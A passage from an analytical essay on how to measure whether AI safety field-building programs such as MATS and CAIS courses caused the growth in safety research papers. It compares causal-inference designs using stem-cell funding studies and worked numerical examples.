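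Even with measured values, the split would describe the growth without explaining it, because the first part may not be due only to language models, or the second only to field-building. *L* could rise partly because of feedback training. The value of *a* could rise because a course persuaded language-model researchers to study safety, or because chatbots gave them more failures to study. Under the narrow definition, a researcher who switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots also raises *a*. A labeling program that recognizes safety more easily in papers about chatbots would raise it too.

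Measuring *a* would still narrow the argument. If *a* had barely changed, the growth of language-model research would account for most of the increase in safety papers, and field-builders would have caused little of it. Someone could measure *a* by taking the Tracker's 55,794 papers and running a classifier on them like the one Xia and colleagues used.

### What field-builders have measured so far

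Field-builders have tried to estimate the effects of their own programs. The most formal attempt is a set of cost-effectiveness models for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, and a prize competition on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers the Atlas Fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends.

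Both sets of models measure benefits in "quality-adjusted research years", which give better research more weight. The tentative results favored the professional programs over paying researchers directly, though CAIS meant its models to support decisions rather than settle them. Any such model needs an estimate of how many participants would have done safety research anyway, which is the point in dispute. The results can therefore help a funder compare assumptions, but they can't show that a program caused any papers.

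MATS, the mentoring program, has asked participants what they might have done without it. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 24 percent said they might have spent the winter on alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said they might have done it with one. Participants could choose several answers, so between 24 and 37 percent thought they might have done alignment research anyway. Twenty-one percent said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. These answers cover one winter, and participants who would have taken another job then could still have moved into safety later.

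*MATS alumni impact analysis* describes a separate survey in which 10 percent of alumni reported that the program sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months. Only 8 percent thought it made the publication's quality "much higher". A paper that appears six months sooner can be counted in the previous year without adding to the total.

*Where do MATS alumni go* describes a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer, and their views of what MATS did for them are "not a controlled estimate".

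*Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of such programs, also notes that one MATS survey had a 46 percent response rate, and that its report combined alumni who thought the program had "possibly" made the difference with those who thought it "probably" had. Suppose 60 percent of respondents fell into that combined group. The true figure for all alumni surveyed could then be anywhere from 28 percent, if none of those who didn't respond agreed, to 82 percent, if all of them did.

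The audit found no study with a comparison group. Chris Clay had collected over 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, and in January 2024 he publicly asked for someone to estimate how many of these people would have entered AI safety without a fellowship. The audit found no sign that anyone had done so. A survey of participants alone can only record what they think would have happened without the fellowship.

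### Four ways to build a comparison

Each of these designs uses a different group to estimate what would have happened without field-building.

| Design | Comparison | Main assumption | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Funded and unfunded topics | They would have grown at the same rate | Public |
| Synthetic control | Safety and a mix of other subfields | The mix would have continued to follow safety's path | Public |
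| Funding line | Applicants just accepted and just rejected | The two groups were otherwise alike | Funders' records |
| Tracing authors | New safety authors and similar researchers | They were equally interested in safety beforehand | Mostly public |

#### Funded and unfunded topics

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed over the same period. One group would be safety topics that received a lot of field-building money, and the other would be topics that did not but were equally tied to language models. For example, a study could compare work on control, deception and dangerous capabilities with work on reducing false answers. Both depend on capable models, so the surge in language models should have helped both.

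Because the topics start at different sizes, it makes sense to compare growth rates. Suppose the funded topics went from 5 papers to 100, and the unfunded ones from 40 to 320:

(100 ÷ 5) ÷ (320 ÷ 40) = 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5

The funded topics grew 2.5 times as much as the unfunded ones. If they had grown at the unfunded rate, they would have had 40 papers, so field-building would account for the other 60. But the estimate starts from only five papers. Treating the counts as random draws gives a 95 percent range for the growth ratio of just under 1 to about 6.5, so even a difference this large could be due to chance.

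The key assumption is that the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the money. A study can check whether they grew at the same rate before the money arrived, but the narrow safety topics had very few papers then. If the assumption is wrong, the most likely reason is that funders chose topics that were about to grow anyway.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, avoided that problem by studying a policy that surprised researchers. In August 2001, the Bush administration restricted federal money for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Furman and colleagues counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on these cells, separating American authors from others. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes.

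RNA interference was a good comparison because it was also an American breakthrough from 1998, in a similar field and of similar importance, but the policy didn't affect it. If American stem-cell research fell behind the rest of the world while American RNA interference research did not, the policy was probably the reason.

Furman and colleagues found that American output was about 59 percent lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at leading universities recovered almost completely, partly because donors replaced the federal money. The Harvard Stem Cell Institute had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

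The recovery matters for AI safety because companies or governments might have replaced philanthropic money in the same way. In that case, field-building could have sped up the growth by a few years without changing the level it eventually reached.

The choice of comparison strongly affected the result. The policy did not apply to research on adult and animal stem cells, but scientists explained that laboratories could easily switch to it from embryonic cells, so the policy affected it indirectly. When Furman and colleagues used this research as the comparison, they found a clear American decline only in 2002 and 2003. A safety study that used a neighboring topic as its comparison could miss a real effect for the same reason.

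AI safety had its own funding shock in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and some groups lost money they were counting on from its Future Fund. ChatGPT came out the same month, but it affected groups with and without FTX grants, so comparing the two would remove much of its effect. However, the groups that lost money may have been too few to give a clear result, and other funders may have replaced what they lost.

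#### A mix of other subfields

If no single topic is a good match for safety, a study can combine several. In the synthetic control method, a program gives each candidate subfield a weight so that their weighted average follows safety's share as closely as possible before field-building began. Afterwards, the estimated effect in each year is:

safety's share − weighted average of the other subfields' shares

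In *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding*, Wei Yang Tham and Staudt used this method to study California's response to the federal stem-cell restrictions. In 2004, the state committed $3 billion over ten years. They found that the state then produced 20 percent more stem-cell publications than a comparison state built in this way. The average quality of the papers changed little.

The data for such a study of machine learning are already public. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) covers all 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 that had usable abstracts, including rejected papers. It uses the authors' keywords to sort about half of them into 45 classes. None of the classes is safety or alignment, so a study would have to add one and remove classes that overlap with it, such as interpretability and adversarial work.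 González-Márquez and Kobak saw no systematic differences in acceptance between subfields, which is more evidence that safety's share of accepted papers rose because researchers submitted more safety papers.

The method assumes that, without field-building, the mix would have continued to match safety. That is doubtful, because language models affected each subfield differently. In the ICLR data, recurrent neural networks (an older way of processing text) declined while diffusion models became popular. A gap between safety and the mix could therefore be due to the surge rather than the grants.

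A standard check is to repeat the calculation for every other subfield, as if each had received the grants. If several show gaps as large as safety's, then safety's gap is weak evidence that the grants caused its growth. With about 40 subfields, safety would need the largest gap to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Sudden surges are common in this field, so another subfield could well have a larger gap.

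A more basic problem is that grants to academic groups began around 2015, but ICLR's public submission records start in 2017 and the Tracker starts in 2019, so neither source covers a period before field-building that could be used for comparison.

Comparing universities would work better. A study could compare a university that opened a safety center in 2021 or later with a mix of universities that did not, chosen to match its output of safety papers from 2017 to 2020. All of them would have had access to the same language models. The most likely problem is that universities opened centers because their researchers were already moving into safety.

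The stem-cell programs also show why one successful case isn't enough. Georgia Tech described a study that compared state-funded stem-cell research with similar fields that the states had not targeted. California and Connecticut did better than expected, but Maryland and New York did not. After Connecticut's state funding began in 2006, about 67 percent of the articles that Connecticut authors published on human embryonic stem cells acknowledged that funding.

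Connecticut's money seems to have had an effect, and most of the papers acknowledged it. Only about one in six safety papers had a visible link to field-building in 2026, which is weak evidence against crediting field-building with most of them. But Connecticut scientists needed money for laboratory work that the federal government wouldn't support, while a safety researcher can follow a research agenda that is free online and have no funding to acknowledge.

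#### Applicants on either side of a funding line

The most convincing evidence would come from people who applied to safety programs. Comparing all successful applicants with all unsuccessful ones would be misleading, because programs try to choose the people most likely to do good work. Applicants also differ from other researchers. Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the NIH's targeted grants.

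An applicant who ranked 120th for a program with 120 places is probably very similar to the one who ranked 121st. If the program accepted one and rejected the other, differences in what such pairs later published are likely to be due to the program. This method is called a regression discontinuity design, and it requires every applicant's score, the program's decisions, and a search for later papers by accepted and rejected applicants.

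This comparison assumes that applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff were otherwise alike, which is false if staff raised the scores of applicants they had already decided to accept. The comparison is also easier if the cutoff was the same for everyone, but until recently the mentors' groups at MATS made their own selections. MATS takes about 120 people per round, with about 100 mentors. The summer 2026 round was the first with a central review of applications.

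The most likely reason for such a study to fail is that it would include too few people. Suppose that half of the accepted applicants near the acceptance cutoff would publish a safety paper within three years, but only 35 percent of the rejected ones would. A study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If each round of a program had 30 people near the cutoff in each group, this would take about six rounds.

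A program could get a cleaner comparison by choosing at random among applicants it can't rank with confidence. Either way, the result would apply only to borderline applicants, since the strongest might have succeeded without the program and weaker ones might have gained little from it. Some rejected applicants would also join other programs, which would make the first one look less effective even if programs in general worked well.

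#### Where new safety authors came from

A study could start with people who have just published their first safety paper and look back, instead of following applicants forward. It would check whether each person had earlier attended a safety course or fellowship, received a safety grant, presented at a safety workshop, or worked with someone who had. It would then do the same for researchers who published on other language-model topics that year and had similar earlier papers, career stages and universities.

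Suppose 60 of 200 new safety authors had such exposure, and 20 of 200 comparable researchers. The odds of exposure are 60 to 140 in the first group and 20 to 180 in the second, so:

odds ratio = (60 ÷ 140) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) ≈ 3.9

If exposure caused the whole difference, the fraction of new safety authors who would not otherwise have entered is approximately:

30% × (1 − 1 ÷ 3.9) ≈ 22%

The approximation works because only a small minority of researchers enter safety in any one year. The comparison group matters because some exposed authors would have written safety papers anyway. Counting all the exposed authors in the example would give 30 percent, which is too high.

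ICLR's records are especially useful for this design because they include rejected papers and their authors' names. Someone whose first safety paper appeared in 2024 may have had one rejected in 2021, before attending any program. Many such cases would suggest that programs attract people who are already committed. Clay's collection of alumni profiles could supply much of the fellowship data.

Matching researchers on earlier work helps, especially since Myers found that closeness to a topic strongly affects who pursues it, but it can't account for interest that leaves no record. Two doctoral students can have nearly identical publications even though only one has been reading about AI risk for years. That student is more likely both to apply for a fellowship and to write a safety paper, so the effect of the earlier interest would look like an effect of the fellowship. Common names also make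 it hard to tell authors apart, and there is no record of who read an influential blog post.

### Effects on researchers whom nobody funded

Economists call it a spillover when a program affects people outside it. For example, a funded researcher may publish a problem list, release code, teach a class or recruit a colleague, and people who benefit may then write safety papers without receiving a grant. Spillovers are central to the case for field-building because most recent safety papers have no visible link to the safety community.

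Comparisons usually undercount these effects. Suppose grants add 60 papers on a funded topic and, through shared methods, another 20 on the unfunded topic that a study uses for comparison. The study would estimate:

60 − 20 = 40 papers

The true total is 60 + 20 = 80, so the study would find only half of it. The grants would appear less effective the more widely the work spread.

Spillovers can also make the estimated effect too large. If ten researchers move from the unfunded topic to the funded one and each writes one paper, the funded topic gains ten papers and the other loses ten. Comparing the two topics would then give an effect of 20 papers, although the total number hasn't changed. Furman and colleagues had a similar worry about using other stem-cell research as a comparison group. Safety programs may also compete with one another for students, supervisors and computers.

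The funding-line design has a similar weakness. An agenda that inspired everyone would help accepted and rejected applicants equally, so comparing them would not show its effect. Comparing universities would miss an agenda that reached all of them. Tracing authors can detect a spillover if there is evidence of it, such as a co-author who attended a course, but will miss one that came through reading or conversation.

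One way to measure spillovers is to sort unfunded researchers by how close they were to the programs. The nearest group could be participants' coauthors, followed by others in the same department, and then researchers at universities with no participants. If entry into safety rose after a program began, and rose most in the nearest group, that would suggest a spillover, especially if entry had been similar in all three groups beforehand. Friends and colleagues often share interests, though, so some of the pattern would probably exist without any program.

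An experiment could measure the spillover within universities. Organizers could choose at random which universities get a new safety course, then compare the number of safety papers by students and staff who did not take it with the number by their counterparts at universities without a course. Courses and student groups have already started at different universities in different years, but organizers probably chose places where people were already interested.

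Someone could also check how many of the 804 safety papers from 2026 with no visible link cite *Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* or other work by funded researchers. Reading a sample of the sentences that contain these citations would help separate papers that used an idea from those that mentioned it in passing.

Such a count would probably still be too low. Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied the spillovers from research grants of $150,000 to $1 million that the US Department of Energy gave to small companies. Myers's slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) show that relying on citations would have missed about half of those spillovers. If that proportion held for safety papers, finding 100 unlinked papers that depended on funded work would suggest a true number of about 200. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but it shows how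 large the missed share can be.

None of these methods can fully measure the influence of the early agendas, because any researcher with an internet connection could read them and there is no unexposed group to compare against. Comparing more exposed researchers with less exposed ones can show whether local programs brought people in, but it can't show how much smaller the whole field would be if nobody had written the agendas.

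### What someone could do now

The topics can be compared using only public data, since the Tracker's labels are public and several funders list their grants. Researchers could also label the same papers with a language model, which would also supply the missing values for the arithmetic above. They should choose the funded and unfunded topics before looking at their growth, because there are so many possible pairs that they could find one to support almost any result.

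Tracing authors would take more work, but it is the better way to use public data on the main dispute, which is about people with no obvious link to the safety community. Researchers could start with ICLR alone. Its records from 2017 to 2024 cover the jump in safety papers and several years before it, and newer submissions are available from the conference. Missing information about courses and fellowships would make exposure look rarer than it was, so the researchers could contact a random sample of authors to estimate how much is missing.

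The funding-line study depends on the programs sharing their records. To study the Long-Term Future Fund, outsiders would need both its funded and rejected applications, along with any scores. MATS has the same kind of information about its applicants. Both programs could give these records to an independent team that matches names to papers and publishes only totals, which would protect people who were turned down. Many papers by applicants to the summer 2026 round won't appear until 2027 or 2028, so MATS still has time to record its rankings and plan the comparison before anyone knows the result.
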